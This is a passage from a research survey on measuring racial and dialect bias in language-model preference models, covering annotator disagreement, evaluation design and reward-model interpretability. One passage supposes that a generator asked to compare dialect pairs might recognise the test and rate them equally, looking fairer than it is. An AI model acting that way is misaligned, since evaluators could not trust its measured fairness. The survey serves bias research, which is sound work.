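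Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, tried more direct training. They first had three language models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets, each with a dialect and a standard version, for 12 traits, including rudeness and intelligence. The models rated the dialect versions less favourably, and the gap generally widened when they saw both versions together. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect was about 52% larger. The researchers then trained a Llama model to give each dialect tweet the ratings it had given the standard version. After training, the gap shrank for about half of the traits when the model rated tweets separately, but when it saw both versions together, the gap shrank for four traits and grew for eight.

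The dialect bias was strongest when a model compared two replies side by side, which is how language models usually label training pairs, as in *Constitutional AI*. Prompt labels don't require this comparison, and a preference model scores each reply separately. So prompt labels may carry less of this bias, provided the generator doesn't itself associate the dialect with the racist prompt.

Recent tests suggest that covert prejudice persists, though its size depends on the method. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) tested ten open models on 260 sentences, asking what sort of tenant, neighbour or roommate the speaker would be. On average, African American English made a negative word about 17% more probable than standard English did. Nigerian Pidgin made negative words 13% more probable, but Nigerian Standard English made them 15% less probable,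 so the models seem to respond to a dialect's prestige as well as to race. These effects were only modestly larger than the effect of a meaningless change, such as whether the person liked red or blue. For Nigerian Pidgin, opposites such as "loud" and "quiet" both became more probable, which doesn't look like a coherent stereotype.

Searches found no matched-guise test of the flagship models released in 2026. The nearest substitute is *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026), which asked 19 models, including GPT-5, yes-or-no questions about texts. Although the toxicity test used only 20 pairs of messages, 18 of the models called messages toxic more often when they were in African American English, by 9.1 percentage points on average. All 19 models also judged writers in the dialect less employable, by an average of 30.5 points. When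 a Black person's name replaced a white person's name in a standard English text, all 19 judged the person slightly more employable. Törnberg suggested that developers had corrected the bias about names, which is easier to notice, but not the bias about dialect.

Even with perfect labels, a preference model cannot learn to recognise some covert racism. Suppose a chatbot suggests less prestigious jobs to people who write in African American English than to equally qualified people who write in standard English. Each suggestion may be polite and reasonable by itself, so the racism is visible only when someone compares the replies to the two groups. A preference model learns from pairs of replies to the same message, so its training data contain no such comparison. Annotators who read one conversation at a time would miss the problem too.

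### Racism that the two prompts do not separate

Early toxicity classifiers relied heavily on individual words, so they missed racist statements that contained no insults and flagged harmless statements that named a minority. Hartvigsen and colleagues designed *ToxiGen* with both mistakes in mind. Another test from that period, HateCheck, includes harmless statements that share words with hateful ones, such as replies that quote hate speech to condemn it.

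Today's language models seem to react much less to a mere sign of someone's race. In Törnberg's experiment, a Black person's name made the models call a text aggressive 1.2 percentage points more often on average, and the difference was statistically significant for only one model. But a name is a weaker cue than a discussion of race, and the texts were harmless, so the result doesn't show how well the models recognise implicit racism. Prompt labels could reintroduce the old mistake, as they did when generator B discussed race mostly under the racist prompt.

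Whether a preference model learns to recognise implicit racism depends on how that racism appears in the generator's replies. Suppose some of generator A's otherwise harmless replies assume that a Black professional must be a junior employee, while the shares of openly racist replies stay at 20% and 70%. The table compares three ways the assumption might occur.

| Where the assumption occurs | Share under the non-racist prompt | Share under the racist prompt | Likelihood ratio with the assumption | Likelihood ratio of harmless replies |
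|---|---|---|---|---|
| in a tenth of otherwise harmless replies | 8% | 3% | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| equally often among all replies | 8% | 8% | 1 | 3.27 |
| mostly under the non-racist prompt | 8% | 1% | 8 | 2.48 |

In the first row, replies with and without the assumption have the same ratio, so an ideal preference model scores them equally. This is likely when the generator doesn't treat the assumption as racist, because neither prompt then changes how often the assumption appears in an ordinary answer. The prompt labels are no better than the model, since they are right on only half of the pairs that compare a reply containing the assumption with a harmless one.

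In the second row, the ideal model learns to give replies containing the assumption a lower score, even though the assumption is equally common under both prompts. The racist prompt produces fewer harmless replies, so a harmless reply is stronger evidence of the non-racist prompt than a reply with the assumption. Equal frequency therefore prevents the model from learning to penalise a form of racism only when, among replies that are otherwise alike, that form is equally common under both prompts.

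Training on the third row would make the preference model favour the assumption. This case is more plausible when the assumption is a patronising compliment, which a generator might write by overcompensating for racism. The higher employability ratings for Black names show that language models can overcompensate in this way.

Selecting replies by score can even make a hidden form of racism more common. In the first row, choosing the higher-scoring of two replies to the non-racist prompt reduces open racism from 20% to 4% but raises the share of replies with the assumption from 8% to 9.6%. With many more replies to choose from, open racism almost disappears and the share with the assumption approaches 10%.

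If the generator never writes some form of racism, the training data contain no examples of it. A preference model might still recognise it, because the text it was first trained on probably included people describing and criticising many kinds of racism. If the model represents the missing form similarly to open racism, learning to give open racism a low score should lower the score of the missing form too.

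This argument is reasonable for well-known coded phrases, which people have often explained in writing. It is weaker for a racist assumption that appears in the generator's replies but does not affect which reply wins, because training on those pairs would tend to remove any penalty for the assumption that the model carried over from earlier training. The argument is weaker still for dialect prejudice, because the model's original training text may have taught both the prejudice and the criticism of it. The models that Hofmann and colleagues tested described African Americans favourably when a prompt named their race, but still made negative judgements of the dialect. An experiment could settle the question by removing one form of racism from the generated pairs and testing whether the preference model still recognised it. None of the studies here did this.

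### When people disagree about what is racist

The pairs discussed so far each have a correct order. But people disagree about what is racist, and Sap and colleagues found in 2022 that raters' identities and beliefs help predict how toxic they find a text. So their disagreements are partly systematic, and collecting more ratings from the same kinds of people would not remove them.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) analysed what a preference model learns from people who disagree. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rating but is missing from the model's input, such as the rater's identity. They proved that, if the data contain every possible pairing equally often, an ordinary preference model ranks replies by their average win rate against all the others. This is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule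 in which each voter's ranking gives points to every candidate.

The rule can produce unintended results. Suppose a message has three possible replies: a joke that relies on a stereotype, a plain answer and a refusal. Sixty per cent of raters find the joke harmless and rank it first, the plain answer second and the refusal third. The other 40% find the joke racist and rank the plain answer first, the refusal second and the joke third.

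| Reply | Wins against the joke | Wins against the plain answer | Wins against the refusal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| joke | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| plain answer | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| refusal | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The preference model would score the plain answer highest, although most raters prefer the joke. If the developers left refusals out of the data, the model would score the joke highest, even though no rater had changed their mind and nobody had decided how much the minority's objection should count.

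Prompt labels involve no raters, but they can have hidden context too. In the *RLCD* experiment, the preference model could not see which of the sixteen pairs of descriptions had produced each training pair. A courteous racist reply might win most comparisons about thoughtfulness or respect and lose only those about racism. The model would have to combine these results into one score, and the weight of racism would depend on how many descriptions mentioned it.

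Averaging raters' opinions may still approximate a common standard. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the learned ranking matches the raters' average opinion if their deviations from that average are independent and follow the same distribution for every reply, and if that distribution meets a mild condition on its shape. Crude racism probably poses little difficulty, since most people would rank it well below a harmless answer. A model that judged such cases better than the prompt labels would be more accurate by almost anyone's standard.

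But the conditions are unlikely to hold for contested cases. People may agree closely about an insult and differ widely about a joke or a remark in dialect, so the deviations do not have the same distribution. The same paper proves that no method can always recover the average opinion from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data, because a comparison records which reply a person preferred but not how strongly. If a joke insults forty raters and mildly amuses sixty, the data are the same as if it mildly bored forty and delighted sixty.

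Instead of hiding the disagreement in a single score, a preference model can estimate how much opinions of each reply vary. In one version of distributional preference learning, the model gives each reply an average score μ and a spread σ. The probability that reply a beats reply b is then

Φ( (μₐ − μ_b) / √(σₐ² + σ_b²) )

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If the joke has an average of 1 and a spread of 2, while the plain answer has an average of 0 and a spread of 0.5, the joke wins 69% of the time. A cautious developer could rank replies by a low estimate instead, such as the score that only 1% of the distribution falls below. That score is about −3.7 for the joke and −1.2 for the plain answer, so the plain answer would come first.

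Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's comparisons, some about helpfulness and others about harmlessness. They measured how often each preference model gave the higher score to a harmful reply when the user's message was a jailbreak, a prompt designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. The last two rows show the second version of their method, which estimates the probability of each of several possible scores.

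| Preference model | Training comparisons | Preferred the harmful reply | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| ordinary | harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| ordinary | both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| distributional, average score | both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| distributional, low estimate | both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Estimating the distribution did not help by itself, but ranking by the low estimate roughly halved the ordinary model's rate of 25.1% and lowered accuracy on helpfulness by two points. Ranking this way could also reduce racism that only some raters recognise, but it could penalise harmless replies in African American English if only some raters consider the dialect offensive. The spread shows that people disagree about a reply, but not whose objection is justified.

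Disagreement between annotators can also decide whether a preference model counts as better than its labels. In the earlier example of 620 decided pairs, the model was right on 580 and the prompt labels on 560. If a second group of annotators reversed the reference labels on just ten of the 40 pairs where only the model was right, both would be right on 570, so changing fewer than 2% of the reference labels would remove the whole improvement. "More accurate" has a fairly clear meaning if the model beats the prompt labels by every group's judgement, but if it does so by only one group's, the claim has to include which group that is.

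## How can one test whether the model has passed its generator?

Testing the claim requires replies that people have judged. Without those judgments, one can see how often a preference model disagrees with its labels, but not which of the two is right. There is no standard way to run this test for racism. The design below is meant to avoid the weaknesses of earlier experiments, which usually compared only some of the relevant judges or scored them on different pairs of replies.

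### One set of pairs, five judges

Researchers would first have the generator answer new messages under the opposite prompts. Several people would then read each reply, without seeing the prompts or any model's score, and judge whether it is racist. Their judgments serve as the reference labels and determine which pairs count as decided.

The generator in the first example, which writes racist replies to 20% of non-racist prompts and 70% of racist ones, would have to write about 1,600 pairs to yield 1,000 decided ones. The safety-trained generator, with rates of 2% and 10%, would have to write about 8,600. Using the preference model to select the pairs that look decided would save reading time, but it would make the model appear more accurate than it is, because the test would leave out the racist replies that the model fails to detect.

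Five judges would then rank the same pairs.

| Judge | How it chooses | What a comparison with the preference model shows |
|---|---|---|
| prompt labels | the reply to the non-racist prompt wins | whether training corrected the labels' mistakes (claim (a)) |
| generator, asked directly | it reads both replies and names the less racist one | whether the preference model judges better than the generator (claim (b)) |
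| generator's likelihood ratio | the reply with the higher ratio wins | whether the preference model is more than a copy of the generator's probabilities |
| preference model | the reply with the higher score wins | – |
| the same model trained on correct labels | the reply with the higher score wins | how much room for improvement remains |

The test should let the generator reason before it answers, since its one-letter answers are easy to beat, and should present each pair in both orders. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five language models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, in which only the applicants' names differed. The models' preference for whichever candidate came first was as large as any demographic effect the researchers measured.

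Testing claim (c) requires a second set of pairs, in which both replies come from the non-racist prompt. The two replies then share a prompt label, but the other four judges can still choose between them. The preference model's accuracy on these pairs is q. With the first generator, 32% of such pairs contain exactly one racist reply, so getting 1,000 of those would require about 3,100 pairs. A third set should come from other chatbots and from people, to test whether the ranking holds on unfamiliar text.

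Researchers should report results for overt racism, implicit racism and dialect separately, and include harmless discussion of race among the non-racist replies. An overall score can hide a failure like the one with generator B, whose ideal model always ranked such discussion below racism. Speakers of African American English should probably write some of the dialect replies, because generators write little in that dialect and rule-based translation can sound unnatural.

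The dialect pairs also shouldn't make their purpose obvious. *FairFund-Bench* (2026) asked 14 language models to divide $10,000 among people in need. When the claimants visibly differed only in race, the median model gave everyone the same amount every time. When their circumstances differed as well, the median share of equal splits fell to 2%, and larger differences between groups appeared. A generator asked to compare two versions of one sentence might likewise recognise the test and rate them equally. A preference model scores each reply separately, so it can't do the same, and an obvious test could make the generator look fairer than the preference model even if it isn't.

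### How many pairs are enough?

Suppose the prompt labels are right on 90% of 1,000 decided pairs and the preference model on 93%.

| | Labels right | Labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 860 | 70 |
| Model wrong | 40 | 30 |

Only the 110 pairs on which either the model or the labels are right, but not both, matter for the comparison. If the two were equally accurate, these pairs would split about evenly, and the difference between the two counts would have a standard error of √110, or about 10.5. The actual difference is 30, or about 2.9 standard errors. Chance would produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, in about four of every thousand tests. If the researchers had scored the labels and the model on separate samples of 1,000 pairs each, the same three-point lead would have been only 2.4 standard errors.

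The result for each kind of racism is much less certain. With 100 dialect pairs and the same percentages, only the model would be right on seven and only the labels on four, a difference of 0.9 standard errors. Detecting a three-point gain on dialect therefore takes about 1,000 dialect pairs. Looking at many groups also makes it more likely that one shows a gain by chance. Vohra and Ravikiran chose their main test before collecting data and adjusted for its 36 comparisons, none of which remained significant.

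Mistakes in the reference labels weaken the test further. If a random quarter of them are wrong, the prompt labels appear right on 70% of pairs and the preference model on 71.5%, so the measured difference halves. The number of disagreements stays at 110, but the expected split is now 62.5 to 47.5, a difference of 1.4 standard errors. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the researchers would need about 4,000 pairs to be as confident as before.

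Researchers could instead ask three people about each pair and take the majority answer, which would be wrong 15.6% of the time. They would then need only about 2,100 pairs, but 6,300 judgements instead of 4,000. If people's mistakes were purely random, it would be more efficient to collect single judgements of more pairs. However, people's mistakes about dialect are not random, and researchers can see where people disagree only if several of them judge the same pair. If the annotators and the preference model both treat the dialect as offensive, their shared error will be counted as a success, however many pairs the test includes.

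### How often do people agree about harm?

An error rate of 25% is realistic for ordinary preference data. Two people who each make random mistakes at rate e agree on a two-way choice with probability (1 − e)² + e². For e = 0.25 this is 62.5%, close to the 63% agreement that Bai and colleagues found between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers.

Labellers on other projects have agreed more often. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that OpenAI screened its labellers for their ability to identify harmful text. The labellers who produced its training data agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons, and a separate group agreed on 77.3%. By the same formula, these rates correspond to individual error rates of about 16% and 13%. But the labellers were judging which reply was better overall, not specifically which was less racist.

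Judgements of harm can become more consistent with practice. Workers labelling *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset of questions and answers rated for safety, at first judged safety and ranked replies in a single step. They disagreed so much about harmlessness that a large part of the rankings was unusable. A change of procedure raised agreement by about 15%, and over two months agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92%. These figures compare the workers with the researchers who checked their work, so the increase partly reflects the workers learning the researchers' standard.

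Annotators can find similar numbers of harmful replies while disagreeing about which replies are harmful. For *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, researchers annotated 400 items a second time. Annotators marked 162 items as harmful in the first round and 170 in the second, but Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.50. In one disputed reply, the chatbot said it would prefer Black Lives Matter to be less confrontational, which one annotator considered harmful and another acceptable.

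*DisaBench* (2026), which covers harms to disabled people, gives a reason to keep disputed cases in the test. Raters disagreed about 143 of its 525 cases, and a further rater judged 57 of those harmful. About 67 of the undisputed cases were harmful, so nearly half of all the harmful cases had been in dispute. Agreement was highest for physical harm and stereotyping, but kappa was only 0.09 for pity and 0.18 for erasure. If racism follows a similar pattern, a test limited to undisputed pairs would leave out much of the implicit racism.

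Moderately consistent labels can still be useful for training. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) collected human labels for borderline prompts that a strong safety classifier had misjudged. Kappa was 0.55, but replacing the original labels with the new ones raised the average F1 score of classifiers trained on the data from 0.800 to 0.811.

### Can a few good labels correct many biased ones?

Developers who have paid for some reference labels may want to train on part of them too. Nanda, Gowal and Uesato studied this in *An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels* (2021), using Civil Comments, a collection of almost two million online comments that people had rated for toxicity. They kept the human labels for 46,232 comments and replaced those for another 878,620 with the average prediction of nine classifiers whose training they had stopped early. These machine labels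 were more biased about identity groups than the human labels, which were also somewhat biased.

The researchers then trained new classifiers in several ways and measured the chance that each scored a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. Training on the human labels alone, or on a mixture of human and machine labels, gave between 94.2% and 94.3%. Training on the mixture and then again on the human labels gave the best result, 94.9%. But the machine labels scored about 95% or 96% on the same measure, so even the best classifier doesn't seem to have surpassed them. One likely reason is that the new classifiers used BERT, the same language model as the classifiers that had produced the labels, and so added little information.

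The most accurate classifiers were not the fairest by every measure. Nanda and colleagues paired harmless comments that mentioned an identity group with harmless comments that did not, and counted how often a classifier gave the first a higher toxicity score. An unbiased classifier would do so half the time. Averaged over 13 groups defined by race, religion, sexuality or gender, every classifier did so between 67.7% and 68.2% of the time. The classifier trained only on human labels was the least biased by this measure, but it was not the most accurate. The classifiers that finished their training on human labels did best when the researchers measured accuracy on comments about each group, but these scores largely rose with overall accuracy.

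Accuracy and fairness therefore conflicted only slightly, by at most half a percentage point. More importantly, all the classifiers remained heavily biased, including the one trained without machine labels. A preference model could similarly be more accurate overall than its prompt labels and still penalise harmless mentions of race, so the test should measure both.

The results also depended heavily on the accuracy of the machine labels. When the researchers raised it from 95% to 95.5%, the benefit of finishing with human labels rather than mixing the two kinds fell from 0.6 points to 0.1.

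Later work has tried to build fairness into the preference model itself. Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, added a term to the usual preference penalty:

preference penalty + λ × unfairness

In one version, unfairness is the difference between groups in the average probability that the model gives to the reply people preferred. Training increases λ when this difference exceeds a chosen limit. Choi and colleagues tested the method on questions about social groups that didn't include enough information to answer, so a model could choose a group only by relying on a stereotype. With Gemma-2-2B, the bias score fell from 14.73 to 6.81, while accuracy fell slightly from 63.9% to 63.2%. With Phi-3-Mini, the bias score fell from 11.91 to 9.15 and accuracy rose from 42.1% to 46.6%.

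The conflict between accuracy and fairness may therefore be avoidable. But Choi and colleagues compared their models with the original language models, not with preference models trained on the same data without the extra term, so the training data may explain some of the improvement. The method's effect also varied by language model when the preference models chose among ten replies, as in claim (c). With Gemma-2-2B, the chosen replies were between 0.19 and 0.46 times as toxic as unselected ones, depending on the definition of fairness. With the other two language models, the ratio was between 0.91 and 1.00. A preference model that agrees with people's choices equally often for every group can also still repeat a mistake that people make about all of them.

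### What does the preference model reward?

A model can do well on a test by following a rule that fails elsewhere, so researchers also need to know what raises and lowers the scores it gives. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo label the texts in Anthropic's 160,800 preference pairs for 19 features, such as harmlessness and eloquence. They then used regression to estimate the feature imprint, which is how many points each feature added to a preference model's score when the other features stayed the same. During training on these pairs, the imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, while that of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81.

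The same analysis could show whether a preference model penalises racism or only mentions of race, but only if the researchers include both as features. With generator B's ideal scores, racism has an imprint of −2.8 when it is the only feature, so the model seems to have learned to penalise racism. When the researchers add mentions of race as a second feature, the imprint of mentioning race is −4.3 and that of racism is +0.4. The model therefore penalises every mention of race, but penalises it slightly less when the reply is racist.

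Feature imprints depend on the language model that marks the features. If that model doesn't detect a covert stereotype, the regression can't estimate its effect.

Revel and colleagues also examined the pairs on which the preference model disagreed with its training labels. It scored the rejected reply higher in 26% of all pairs, and in most of these it had done so before training too. Where GPT-4 Turbo had a preference, it agreed with people on 86% of the pairs that the preference model ranked as people did both before and after training, but on only 34% of the pairs that the model ranked the opposite way both times. Some of the model's disagreements may therefore be corrections, as claim (a) predicts. But two language models can share a misconception, so people would have to judge these pairs again to find out whether the model was right.

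### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also study a preference model's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to describe each pattern of activity as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. They interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it, and can remove the feature to see how the preference model's score changes.

Riggs and Brinkmann (2024), in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, used the method on a 7-billion-parameter preference model trained on Anthropic's data. Some of the features they found were crude. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its score, while web addresses lowered scores. A reader then found 940 pairs in the training data in which only the rejected reply had a web address, and 199 in which only the preferred reply did. The model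 had evidently learned the more common pattern, much as a model trained on generator B's replies would learn to penalise mentions of race. However, removing the features usually explained only part of the difference in score. Another reader doubted that the method was better than simply reading high-scoring replies and editing them to test a guess.

Finding a feature for racism alone may be difficult. *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2025) looked for the features that differed most between preferred and rejected replies in about 102,000 pairs, mostly about safety. The top feature out of 16,384 responded to harmful, sexually explicit or discriminatory content, without separating the three. To isolate racism, researchers would need pairs that differ in racism but not in rudeness, sexual content or mentions of race.

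Shi and colleagues also used 32 safety features to find pairs whose labels looked wrong or uninformative. Removing the worst 4% raised a small preference model's score on safety tests from 92.3 to 94.2, whereas removing a random 4% raised it only to 93.0. They then flipped 5% of the labels. Flipping random labels left the safety score at 92.8, but flipping the labels of the pairs with the clearest difference in safety lowered it to 71.8, although the score for ordinary conversation did not fall. The same number of wrong labels therefore did much more damage when they were concentrated in a recognisable kind of pair, and a general test would have missed it.

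In two other designs, *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) and *SparseRM* (2025), the preference model calculates its score directly from such features. A developer could then see whether a low score came from a feature for insults or from one for mentions of race. But the names of features are interpretations, and a feature labelled "racism" might respond to all texts in a certain dialect.

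### Searching for unwanted preferences

Feature imprints require a list of features to test. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) used language models to generate this list. One model read replies with their scores and suggested qualities the preference model might be rewarding. Others rewrote replies to add the suggested quality, changing as little else as possible. If the addition raised the score but a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, preferred the version without it, the researchers counted it as a bias. The search then produced variations on the most promising suggestions and tested those too.

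Wang and colleagues applied the method to Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open preference model, on 20 topics. The search found 17 candidates, and 10 of them passed a final test on new messages. In answers about politics, for example, the model preferred three spaces between words to one. In another test, adding invented details to answers about fictitious events raised the score by an average of 2.52 points, although the judge preferred those versions only 16% of the time.

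This method gives better evidence of cause than a regression does, because the rewritten reply differs from the original mainly in one respect. Researchers could use it to add a stereotype, dialect or a harmless mention of race to a reply and see how the score changes. Wang and colleagues did not do this, as none of their topics was about race.

The search would probably miss a covert form of racism that appears in 1% of replies. When Wang and colleagues planted known biases, the first stage found them most often if many of the sampled replies had the quality in question and many did not. The search also can't find a prejudice that the judge shares. For example, a judge with the dialect bias that Törnberg found might approve of a preference model that penalises African American English. Speakers of the dialect would be better judges for those cases.

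A final check is to change the user's message instead of the reply. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) scored identical replies under two versions of a message that differed only in a demographic detail. Another model in the Skywork-V2 series systematically gave higher scores when the message indicated a white or male person. This difference alone can't change how the model ranks replies to one message, but the model also favoured replies tailored to the version of the message it was scoring. Training a chatbot on these scores would therefore reward it for treating the groups differently, and a test on pairs of replies to the same message can't detect this.
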